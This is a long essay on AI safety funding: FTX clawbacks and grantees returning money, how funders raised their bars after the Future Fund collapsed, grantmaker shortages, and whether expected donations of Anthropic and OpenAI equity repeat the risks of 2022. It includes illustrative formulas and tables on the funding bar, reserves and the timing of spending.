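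Under the plan, repayment "in full" also meant only the dollar value of customers' holdings on the day FTX went bankrupt. The price of bitcoin had since roughly tripled, so a customer with $10,000 in bitcoin on that day would receive $10,000 for coins now worth about $30,000. One commenter thought customers had a better moral claim to this lost gain than innocent grantees had to their grants.

But by the summer of 2024, money that grantees returned might not have reached those customers. Axios' *FTX, Alameda ordered to pay $12.7B to creditors* (2024) reports that most creditors were getting more than their claims were worth on the day of the bankruptcy, but that many had already sold those claims to firms that specialize in distressed assets. The case for returning unspent money was therefore strongest in the first year or so, when customers expected heavy losses and most still held their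 claims. The case was always weaker for money already spent, because grantees could repay it only by cutting their work or asking other donors, who had even less to do with FTX.

Small grantees who wanted to return their money sometimes could not get the FTX estate to take it. Elizabeth Van Nostrand tried to return the unspent fifth of her $33,000, but she wrote in *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* that the estate was not returning her calls. She planned to wait another month and then donate the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks. Another grantee, whose grant was probably too small to be worth a lawsuit, waited for the November 2024 deadline to pass and then donated the full grant to global poverty charities.

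## The funding bar after the collapse

When FTX failed, the people it had drawn into AI safety applied to the remaining funders for money. Those funders could not pay for everything that they and the Future Fund would have supported together, so they raised their bars for funding. The projects that fell below the new bars are some of the best evidence of what the marginal grant of 2022 was worth.

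### Why the bar rises when money leaves and people stay

If a funder makes its best grants first, a smaller budget raises its bar, and so does a larger supply of good proposals.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, described a rule of thumb for this in a March 2024 review on the website of Coefficient Giving, as the organization is now known. Where it has no clear data, it assumes that 1% less money in a field makes the marginal grant about 1% more cost-effective. A simple extension of this rule makes the bar depend on the number of projects looking for money (N) as well as on yearly spending (S):

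bar = N / S

Suppose a field has 100 projects and spends $50 million a year. A new donor doubles the spending, which attracts another 50 projects, and then the donor disappears.

| Stage | Projects | Yearly spending | Bar (projects per $1M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new donor | 100 | $50M | 2 |
| During the boom | 150 | $100M | 1.5 |
| After the donor leaves | 150 | $50M | 3 |

The bar ends up twice as high as during the boom and 50% higher than before it. A project with a value of 2.5 would have received money at either earlier stage but now gets none, even though the project hasn't changed.

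A funder can save what it doesn't spend, so its bar also depends on how much funding it expects in the future. Berger wrote that his staff had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse cut the funding they expected for work on catastrophic risks by more than half, which under the rule of thumb should more than double the value of the marginal grant. The loss of these future grants gave Open Philanthropy a reason to raise its bar.

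### The pause and the ranking

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, which covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It kept making some urgent grants that looked very likely to clear any new bar, and it invited applications from FTX grantees left without funding. The pause ended around the turn of the year. A month later Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, explained the new bar in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). He wrote that staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders.

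Each team leader ranked their own team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists. One grant was supposed to rank above another if the staff would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first $1 million may do much more good than the next. Then they divided the list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier.

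To decide what they could afford, they calculated how much they could spend each year if they wanted to use up their longtermist money in 20 to 50 years. If capital earns a yearly return r after inflation, a funder that wants to spend the same amount every year for n years can spend this share of its starting capital:

r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

With the 5% return that Karnofsky used, each $1 billion would allow the following spending. The ten-year row is an addition to his figures.

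| Time to spend everything | Share of starting capital per year | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | $130M |
| 20 years | 8% | $80M |
| 50 years | 5.5% | $55M |
| Never | just under 5% | just under $50M |

Karnofsky and his colleagues settled on funding everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky called the exercise messy and said the final choice relied heavily on intuition.

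Under the new bar, spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace. Open Philanthropy was therefore planning to spend about 4% of its longtermist capital a year, less than the 5% return it assumed. It was holding money back because it expected good opportunities to grow faster than its capital over the next few years.

One commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, asked why anyone who expected very advanced AI soon would plan over 20 to 50 years instead of five or ten. Shortening the plan from 20 years to ten would have raised the affordable budget by about 60% and lowered the bar. Karnofsky answered that extra capital might be very valuable in a final "crunch time", when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a modest chance of slower AI progress justified saving some money. He added that he had looked over the ranking and did not think the grants below the bar were strong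 enough to justify spending faster. This is fairly direct evidence that the marginal grants were not very good by his standards.

### What the 55% figure reveals

By dollar value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months ranked in tier 4 or better, and about 70% ranked in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky estimated that 55% would have qualified under the new bar.

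Haydn Belfield, a commenter, searched the public database and counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million. At 55%, about $129 million of that would have passed the new bar and $106 million would have failed. But the ten largest grants made up more than half of the total, and one grant of $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, made up 17%. Judgments about a few very large grants could therefore have changed the 55% figure substantially. Another commenter asked whether the new bar affected individuals and organizations equally, and apparently got no answer.

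Karnofsky denied that the other 45% had been bad grants. He wrote that the bar had become much higher because other funders had less money and the field had grown. His argument is sound, since a grant can be worth making at one bar and not at a higher one. Still, if almost half of the money in a portfolio falls below a new bar, much of that portfolio went to grants that were not far above the old bar.

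As a rough estimate, Open Philanthropy's default rule of thumb implies that cutting spending to 55% of its old level would raise the bar by a factor of 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, so the lowest-ranked $106 million would have done between 1 and 1.8 times as much good per dollar as the worst grant Open Philanthropy was then willing to make. Benjamin Todd asked Karnofsky whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before. Karnofsky had no good answer, because the staff had ranked the grants without estimating the value of each, so the 1.8 rests only on the rule of thumb.

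One grant that failed the new bar had paid for Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought for conferences and retreats. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had considered the purchase when FTX's huge commitments made money look abundant, which "lowered our own bar". After the collapse, Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell the house. Berger regretted the grant because the house had become a symbol of hypocrisy and had hurt the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it. He didn't think failing a later bar made the grant a mistake, because he thought a funder that never makes such grants in good times is probably spending too cautiously.

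The Abbey also suggests that at least one other donor spent more freely when the Future Fund arrived, so the field may have had to absorb more new money than the fund itself granted.

Open Philanthropy's ranking also came close to testing the Future Fund's marginal grants, because it ranked some of them alongside Open Philanthropy's own. But Karnofsky gave percentages only for Open Philanthropy's grants, which he thought would be easier to interpret. Commenters asked him to publish the whole list. Others objected that readers would mistake a verdict on one grant for a verdict on the whole organization, and that staff had ranked the grants quickly for a different purpose. Habryka and Peter Wildeford, who ran the research group Rethink Priorities, both offered to have their tiers made public. The list doesn't seem to have appeared, so nobody outside Open Philanthropy can say whether FTX's grants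 ranked lower. The only hint is favorable, since Open Philanthropy later reported that its call for applications from FTX grantees had led it to strong opportunities.

### Other causes of the squeeze

The bar rose both because FTX collapsed and because Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half over 2022, largely due to a drop in Meta's share price. By March 2024, those assets had recovered about half of the loss.

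Open Philanthropy's global health grants offer a rough comparison, because the Future Fund gave little to global health. There too, Open Philanthropy raised its bar by about a factor of two, mainly because its assets had fallen. So the longtermist bar would probably have risen a good deal in 2023 even if FTX had survived, but grantees who failed the new bar could have applied to the Future Fund instead.

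Berger estimated that the number of projects above a fixed funding bar, across all catastrophic risks, was also growing, by about 50% a year, though there were early signs of a slowdown. A funder would have had to increase its spending just as fast to keep its bar constant. Some of the growth in projects came from people whom FTX's money had attracted, so the Future Fund probably helped to raise the bar both by attracting them and by collapsing.

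### What the Long-Term Future Fund's marginal grants looked like

The most detailed picture of a changing bar comes from the Long-Term Future Fund. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund it if the average score is high enough. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) reports that the required score was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and then 2.9. It uses fictional but typical applications, blended from real ones, to show what the fund would support at different budgets over six months.

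With only $100,000, the fund would pay $55,000 for a highly recommended computer scientist to spend a year looking for new ways in which AI models fail. With about $5 million, which corresponded to a required score of 2.5, it would also pay $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about AI into Spanish. At the old required score of 2.0, it would add an $85,000 grant for someone who had already received money to learn about machine learning safety but had produced few results. Zhang also said that a common borderline applicant was a recent graduate of a top university with a research idea that their mentor liked but the fund's managers found unexciting. Such an applicant would typically have been just above the bar before November 2022 and just below it afterwards.

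These examples suggest that the marginal small grant in 2022 was a modest gamble on a person rather than an obvious waste. But they come from another funder's applicants, and the Future Fund's regrantors may have accepted better or worse applicants.

Zhang and Parikh also came close to measuring absorptive capacity by estimating how much money the fund could use at a fixed standard. In 2023 it could have spent $7.5 million in six months on applications that met the old score of 2.0. It had never spent that much in any six months before the collapse, because too few applications were good enough. Applications had since risen in number and quality. If the managers scored consistently, the amount of work this fund could support at its 2022 standard had grown after the boom ended.

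The fund wanted to spend $1 million a month, but its income had not kept up. *EA Funds organisational update*, an August 2023 notice from the body that runs the fund, predicted monthly donations of $120,000, to which Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for every one donated. The total of $360,000 would leave $640,000 a month of projects above the bar unfunded. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) attributed the low donations partly to the poor performance of technology shares and cryptocurrencies and partly to other organizations also being short of money. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, said that the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but that he was unsure about anything beyond roughly $2 million.

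About two weeks after this appeal, the fund had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the matching money. That was a little over half of its six-month target, and Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money. The gap had been small, at $640,000 a month or less than $8 million a year, about 1% of what Open Philanthropy was giving to all its causes. But the bar still affected individuals. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a list of borderline cases from late 2024, includes a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception by AI systems.

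### Money without grantmakers, and grantmakers without money

In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. Grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked good projects, not money, but he said this had reversed in the previous month or two. He was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on word of mouth.

Open Philanthropy's staff had told a commenter the opposite at a conference, that they had too few people who could judge AI safety grants. Both accounts were probably accurate, because the two funders made different kinds of grants. Another commenter calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. If a small grant takes almost as long to judge as a large one, a funder short of staff will favor large grants to organizations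 it already knows. A new researcher who needs $10,000 may then find it harder to get money than an established group that needs $1 million.

Open Philanthropy's own accounts support the staff's complaint. Its grantmaking on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff only doubled. Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023) says that its teams had turned down promising opportunities because they had no time to investigate them. The teams also thought they were probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars that they could have redirected with more hours of work.

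Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for funding marginal projects, but it was also missing projects that might have cleared the new bar easily. Another grantmaker would have helped these projects more than another million dollars would have.

Existing groups could also get more work out of the money they had. A commenter from FAR AI wrote that some spending from when funding was plentiful was no longer justified. They suggested moving cash from accounts that paid no interest to funds that paid about 5%, bargaining harder over computing and rent, and replacing private offices with shared ones. Moving $5 million into such a fund would earn $250,000 a year, enough to employ another researcher. The availability of these savings in mid-2023 suggests that plentiful money had made some groups careless, but not that their research was poor.

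Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, a rate of spending that Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called too slow in retrospect. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. That disappointment is evidence that some of the money given before 2023 achieved less than Open Philanthropy had hoped. But Berger also thought his team had been slow to see that better AI models were making safety research more productive, so the old results were a poor guide to what new grants could do. The shortage of grantmakers has lasted into 2026, according to *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*.

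### Whether the field shrank

Philanthropic funding for AI safety fell after 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million that year, and Open Philanthropy more than $70 million, according to a commenter on Wentworth's post. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total at about $7 million. Together with estimates from grant records for the next two years, these give the following totals:

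| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $70M | $46M | $64M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7M | $30M | $13M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5M | $4M | $4M |
| FTX Future Fund | $32M | none | none |
| **Total** | **$114M** | **$80M** | **$81M** |

The total fell by about 30% in 2023. The older funders together gave about $80 million in all three years, because Jaan Tallinn's increase in 2023 made up for Open Philanthropy's drop. On these figures, they did not replace what FTX had promised. The money grantees actually received fell by less, since FTX never paid some of its $32 million. Multi-year grants also make the yearly totals uneven. By 2024, newer sources such as the US National Science Foundation and OpenAI were adding about $30 million, which brought the total back to roughly its 2022 level.

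The number of people in the field seems to have grown throughout. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety and 500 in related work such as policy, up from the same author's 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. Its fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21% a year.

But this study could not have detected a dip in 2023. It uses each organization's current number of staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as having 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded. If a group had ten people in 2022, laid off five in 2023 and has ten again today, the study shows ten in every year. It can also miss groups that closed. One person commented under the EA Funds notice that a bad experience as an applicant was a significant part of their decision to shut down AI Safety Support, a group that helped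 newcomers.

Founding dates are more useful because they don't depend on guesses about past staff numbers. The study's list includes about 14 technical groups founded in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The dip in 2023 fits a brief slowdown after the collapse, but the numbers are so small that chance could explain it. Some of the new groups also never depended on philanthropy, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, which is one of the ten from 2023 and accounts for about 50 of the 600 technical staff.

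OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Over the following year governments set up safety institutes, and a commenter on Wentworth's post was stunned by how many skilled people were moving from other fields into interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Berger noted that attention to AI risk had surged but little new philanthropic money had followed. ChatGPT probably worsened the funding shortage even as it helped the field grow, because it brought in applicants faster than donors.

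The timing of the shortage fits this explanation. If the loss of FTX had been the whole cause, grantmakers should have run short in the winter of 2022, but Wentworth heard about the shortage the following summer. Others in the discussion disagreed with his dates. One said that money had been tight ever since the collapse, and that the summer's grant rounds only made this obvious, as people who had started projects during the boom applied for more. Nobody seems to have records of when applicants first entered the field, which would help separate those attracted by FTX's money from those who came because of ChatGPT.

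## Whether the 2022 experience applies to larger inflows

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year, as much as the Future Fund had said it might give to all its causes combined. People who own shares in AI companies may later give much more. The events of 2022 are a useful guide to this funding only if the conditions that caused the damage then still exist.

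### How much money is coming

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Outside estimates based on grant records put the 2024 total at only $64 million, probably because they miss some grants and include fewer kinds of work. By Coefficient's own figures, its spending will have grown about sixfold in two years.

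Other funders plan to grow too. Their figures below are rough estimates based mainly on public statements.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Smaller funders | about $30M | about $50M |
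| **Total** | **about $500M** | **about $1.8B** |

The totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. Longview's 2026 figure is an estimate made by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's figure includes money for biosecurity and cybersecurity. Even so, total funding has probably at least tripled in a year.

Money from Anthropic would add to this. The largest part would be the founders' pledge of 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the November 2026 offering. KSL reports that Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the offering's valuation, and that it matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, in Spear's magazine, cites an estimate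 by The Economist that share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI could release $430 billion for charity.

Very little of this has visibly reached AI safety. The founders' pledge is not binding, and they have not said when they will give or to whom, according to Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026). The only founder's gift that KSL mentions is for a government savings program for children. In October, a philanthropy consultant who said he was closely involved told Spear's that he saw no hard evidence of billions being committed. Before the offering, the company gave $20 million to a group that backs political candidates who favor AI safety rules.

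Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, as The New Indian Express notes in *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), so AI safety will probably get a share of their donations. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and no outsider knows how the founders would divide their money.

### What happened when one team tripled

The best evidence that AI safety can absorb much more money comes from Coefficient's technical safety team. Jake Mendel, who had joined a year earlier, wrote in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) that the team had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025. Its headcount had tripled, and its members thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. They believed they had found about three times as much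 excellent work to fund, and three times as much borderline work.

If they were right, the team was short of grantmakers in 2024, not projects. Under Open Philanthropy's rule of thumb, spending 3.5 times as much on a fixed supply of projects should cut the value of the marginal grant to about 29% of what it was. To avoid a decline, the team would have had to increase the supply of projects almost as fast as its budget.

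Mendel said he spent most of his time getting better proposals, by describing research he wanted to fund, pitching ideas to researchers and urging applicants to aim higher. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something more ambitious, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. Investors later gave it one of the highest valuations in its class at Y Combinator, a startup program. As with Elicit, the valuation is better evidence of commercial promise than of any effect on safety.

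One of Mendel's colleagues added that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and interpretability, because nobody else knew those areas as well. So hiring a specialist can expand the range of work a team is able to fund well, as well as dividing the same applications among more readers.

The people who made the grants were also the ones who judged that quality had held up, and Mendel didn't explain how they judged it. Many of the grants were less than a year old. Mendel was also writing to recruit grantmakers, so he had a reason to stress how much another one could achieve. The Future Fund's staff had been similarly pleased with their regranting after four months. The comparison year, 2024, was also easy to beat. Berger thought the team had spent too slowly that year, and some of the growth may have gone to good projects that were already waiting.

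A commenter on Mendel's post thought most of Coefficient's grantmakers did not understand the hardest parts of the alignment problem well enough to fund the work that experienced researchers value. If that is true, the team could have kept quality constant by its own standards while overlooking better projects. Still, the team's report is more encouraging than anything from 2022, because it compares two budgets and so gives some evidence about the quality of the marginal grants as well as the average.

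### A few dozen evaluators

The 2025 result may not hold for 2026, because Coefficient has since changed how it judges grants. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to set up an institute, about as fast as the Future Fund aimed to be. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, wrote in the forum discussion *What’s the case for hiring more grantmakers* that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders in general were investigating grants less rigorously than a year before.

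Coefficient's grants have also grown. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks came in 2026. Three recent grants total almost $300 million: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Future Fund also moved most of its money through a few large grants, but AI safety now has groups that can ask for such sums. Redwood and Epoch had years of work for Coefficient to examine, though Resolution, which received the largest of the three grants, did not.

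Hazell estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If it is roughly right, each person handled between $8 million and $17 million in 2025 and would have to handle $30 million to $60 million in 2026. Coefficient seems comfortable with amounts that large. In *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

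The founders' pledge would require many more people. The shares and periods in this table are invented, and the staff numbers cover only the pledge.

| Share of the $112B for AI safety | Period | Per year | Grantmakers at $30M each | Grantmakers at $10M each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | $1.1B | 37 | 112 |
| 30% | 10 years | $3.4B | 112 | 336 |
| 30% | 5 years | $6.7B | 224 | 672 |

Quality could decline unnoticed between the last two columns. A funder can always get from $10 million per person to $30 million by making bigger grants and asking fewer questions, and its accounts won't show whether the extra money does any good.

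Scott Alexander, a blogger who has judged grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage of grantmakers was so severe. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he listed five established groups, including METR and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to find such groups, and he could not see why Coefficient didn't do the same. Muehlhauser replied that a good group might still lack money because it wanted a wider range of donors, its next project fell below Coefficient's bar, or Coefficient had no time to reassess it so soon. He also expected his new staff to spend most of their time working out which organizations should exist and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than judging an application.

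Of the problems Muehlhauser lists, only the lack of time comes from having too few grantmakers. Temporary evaluators could probably handle more of the renewals, as Alexander argues, but Muehlhauser is probably right that they couldn't create new organizations. By September, Coefficient had moved somewhat closer to Alexander's position by making quicker decisions on grants clearly above its bar.

### What resembles 2022

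The new wealth depends heavily on the valuations of a few companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026. By November the pledge was worth three times as much, but it could lose those gains if Anthropic's valuation fell.

Having many donors offers less protection if they all own similar shares. The wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff depends on Anthropic's value, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund most of Coefficient's work, made their fortune from Facebook and invested early in Anthropic, although they have moved that stake into a nonprofit. A crash in AI shares could therefore reduce the assets of most of AI safety's largest funders at the same time. Something similar happened in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's assets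 fell by about half and FTX failed.

People are also making plans around money that has not arrived. Coefficient says it is expanding partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be ready for them. Its own grants cover current salaries, so those don't depend on donations from Anthropic's founders. But Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity on a three-year grant and Redwood is growing on a two-year one. If the new donors have not appeared when those grants end, groups like these will all need renewals from a funder that may have less money by then.

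Career changes carry the same risk. Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient is looking for people to found ambitious AI safety organizations, and it thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Someone who leaves such a job may give up valuable shares and find it hard to return. Rowe describes daily pressure to move to San Francisco and offers of very well-paid jobs with no clear benefit to the world, which reminded him of the months before FTX collapsed.

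### What has changed since FTX

Nobody has found evidence of fraud at Anthropic, which has a product and real revenue. Rowe, despite his unease, calls it a legitimate company. Jeff Kaufman, who has written about the expected donations, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts from employees' honestly earned shares. That seems right for shares that people own and donate themselves. Gifts from the company itself, such as the matching shares, would be slightly less secure.

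More donors are also giving through professional funders. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2025, more than double the year before, though that total covers all its causes, not only AI safety.

AI safety also has far more people than in 2022, but its staff has grown much more slowly than its funding. If the whole staff grew at the 21% a year estimated for technical staff, it would have grown by a little under half in the two years in which Coefficient's spending grew sixfold, so spending per person would be about four times as high.

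Some of that extra money will pay for later years of multi-year grants, and some will pay for computing. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, which can absorb a lot of money without anyone having to train or manage new staff. The small personal grants that made up most of the Future Fund's AI list could hardly absorb money this way. Coefficient also encourages higher salaries to compete for top talent, but these will help only if they attract people who would otherwise work elsewhere.

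Many of the new donors may use donor-advised funds. A donor gives money or shares to a charity that runs such a fund, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. The donor can't take the gift back. If the fund sells the shares and buys a mix of other investments, a later fall in Anthropic's share price won't reduce the money available for grants. FTX's donors never committed their money irrevocably in this way.

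Money in a donor-advised fund is committed to charity, but American law doesn't require an individual account to pay any of it out by a given date, so grantees can't plan around one. These funds held over $326 billion in fiscal 2024, and more than a third of the accounts make no grants in a typical year. There is no public total for how much Anthropic's staff have put into donor-advised funds.

### When donors' wealth depends on the company under review

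Unlike the Future Fund's AI grantees, who had no reason to study FTX, many of those who could receive Anthropic money study Anthropic. They test its models, check its safety claims and advise governments on how to regulate it, and their findings could affect the value of the donors' shares.

Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's development, noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits most likely to review it, according to Transformer. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has been stricter in practice. Epoch accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI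 Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from AI company employees.

A reviewer that expects donations from Anthropic's staff may soften a report without being threatened or asked to, much as Nathan Young hesitated to insult Bankman-Fried. Selection could have a larger effect. Donors who think Anthropic is doing roughly the right thing will tend to fund groups that agree, so those groups will grow while groups that want to halt AI development stay small. The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. She is a disappointed applicant, and Coefficient could simply disagree with her strategy, but it would be hard to prove such critics wrong if the field depended on Anthropic money. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the same concern about a company's workforce becoming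 the main funder of the groups meant to oversee it.

A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested that, as safeguards, groups could publish how much of their income comes from people with a large stake in AI companies, and cap that share. The commenter also suggested that the most sensitive groups could refuse large gifts from these people and get longer grants from other donors, with independent protection against losing a renewal for the wrong reasons.

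These safeguards would work best if donors without AI shares paid for auditors and critics, and Anthropic's staff paid for things like training, basic research and global health. The same total could then support the same projects with fewer conflicts of interest. Pooled funds would need care, because a reviewer that turns down an Anthropic employee's check can still receive the money through an intermediary. It would also be hard to find enough independent donors, because many of the largest donors own AI shares.

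### Remedies, judged by what failed in 2022

More grantmakers would have helped the Future Fund, which stopped its open call partly because its staff lacked time, but hiring them is slow. The number of program staff working on catastrophic risks at Coefficient grew only about 2 to 2.5 times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, by Hazell's quick count from archived staff lists. When Mendel received his offer, he learned that no other candidates were left, and in May 2026 Coefficient extended a deadline because too few people had applied. Hazell and Muehlhauser agree that young generalists can do the job well, but each needs an experienced manager, and managers are scarcer. Mistakes in grantmaking also do more harm than mistakes in research, where a supervisor can read a paper before it goes out. Since the team wants people who could succeed as researchers, each hire may also reduce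 the amount of research done in the field.

Regranting partly solves this problem. The commenter who criticized Coefficient's technical judgment had sent it a list of about ten people who might make good grantmakers. Many of them didn't want to leave research but would be interested in a regranting program. The Future Fund's experience suggests that such people would find projects the staff had missed but wouldn't distribute much money. More than 100 regrantors gave out about $12 million a month in 2022, or at most $1.4 million a year each on average, so distributing $1 billion a year that way would take about 700 of them. A funder that wants to spend billions quickly will need other methods as well.

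Multi-year grants paid in advance would have spared people like Korbinian Kettnaker, the doctoral student whose money never came. Payment in advance protects a grantee against a donor who runs short of money or loses interest, but much less against clawback. It also makes a failing project harder to stop funding. A funder could pay for the first year upfront and put the rest irrevocably into a separate fund, which would release it when the project meets agreed milestones.

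Reserves and limits on one donor's share work together. If a group has m months of spending in the bank and loses a donor who provided a share s of its budget, it can continue without cuts for

m / s months

A group with six months of reserves would last seven and a half months after losing a donor who provides 80% of its money, and two years after losing one who provides 25%. The Long-Term Future Fund was still appealing for money nine months after FTX failed, so the group that lost 80% would probably have had to lay people off and the group that lost 25% would not. Groups should tell donors that they are building reserves. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* said they would be furious to learn that a charity was quietly investing donations instead of spending them.

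A strict limit on the share of a group's income that any one donor can provide would currently leave much of the available money unspent. Coefficient expects to provide more than half of all AI safety funding in 2026. If no group could take more than 25% of its income from Coefficient, and other donors gave $780 million, Coefficient could spend at most $260 million of its $1 billion. The limit makes more sense as a goal for established groups than as a rule for new ones, which often start with a single donor. It also assumes that donors fail independently, so it protects a group much less if its donors all own Anthropic shares.

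The lesson people most often draw from FTX is that funders should release money more slowly. Young wrote that if the community had listened to Phil Trammell, who argued for saving, it would have put much of the FTX money aside and things might have gone quite differently. Another commenter pointed out that the estate could have clawed back a lot of the money, especially if it was unspent. The second argument is stronger, because saving helps only when the money is honestly earned and no longer tied to the donor's company.

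### The case for speed and the case for patience

Coefficient gives two main reasons for moving quickly. Many experts now think that AI capable of transforming society could arrive within a few years, and safety work that starts after that may be too late. Organizations also need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. Muehlhauser said that if Coefficient hires one grantmaker too few, tens of millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year.

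Kaufman argues for giving early because, if other donors will put far more money into the field next year, money is scarcer now and each dollar does more. His argument doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives.

The argument for saving money to spend later is strongest when a problem will last. Commenters on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* debated it using the example of a poor country that will stay poor for 200 years unless someone helps it start growing. Spending $1 million now has a 1% chance of bringing 200 better years, for an expected gain of two years. Investing the money for a century would turn it into $868 million, which might have a 4% chance of bringing 100 better years, for an expected gain of four. Waiting has the higher expected gain because the country still needs help a century later. With AI, the chance to make a difference may end long before savings have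 had time to grow.

A simple formula brings these arguments together. Let r be the yearly return on savings, h the chance that powerful AI arrives during the year and makes the money useless for safety, and m the value of next year's marginal grant compared with this year's. Waiting a year multiplies the good that a dollar does by

(1 + r) × (1 − h) × m

Waiting is better if the result is above 1. With the 5% return that Karnofsky used and no change in the quality of grants (m = 1), spending now is better if h is above about 5%. Many people in AI safety would put h higher than that.

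The value of m can easily matter more than h. If new donors double the field's spending next year while the number of projects grows by half, the earlier rule for the funding bar gives m = 0.75. Waiting then loses a fifth of the money's value, even with no chance that powerful AI arrives. This is Kaufman's case. If the field has too few evaluators this year but will have trained many more by next year, m might be 1.5, and waiting would be better even with h at 20%.

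Donors would also value savings if the expected money failed to come. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy's marginal grant became perhaps 1.8 times as good, so a donor who had held cash since early 2022 could have done more good with it in 2023. A donor whose savings were in shares that fell by half, as Open Philanthropy's assets did, would have done slightly less good by waiting, since half of 1.8 is 0.9.

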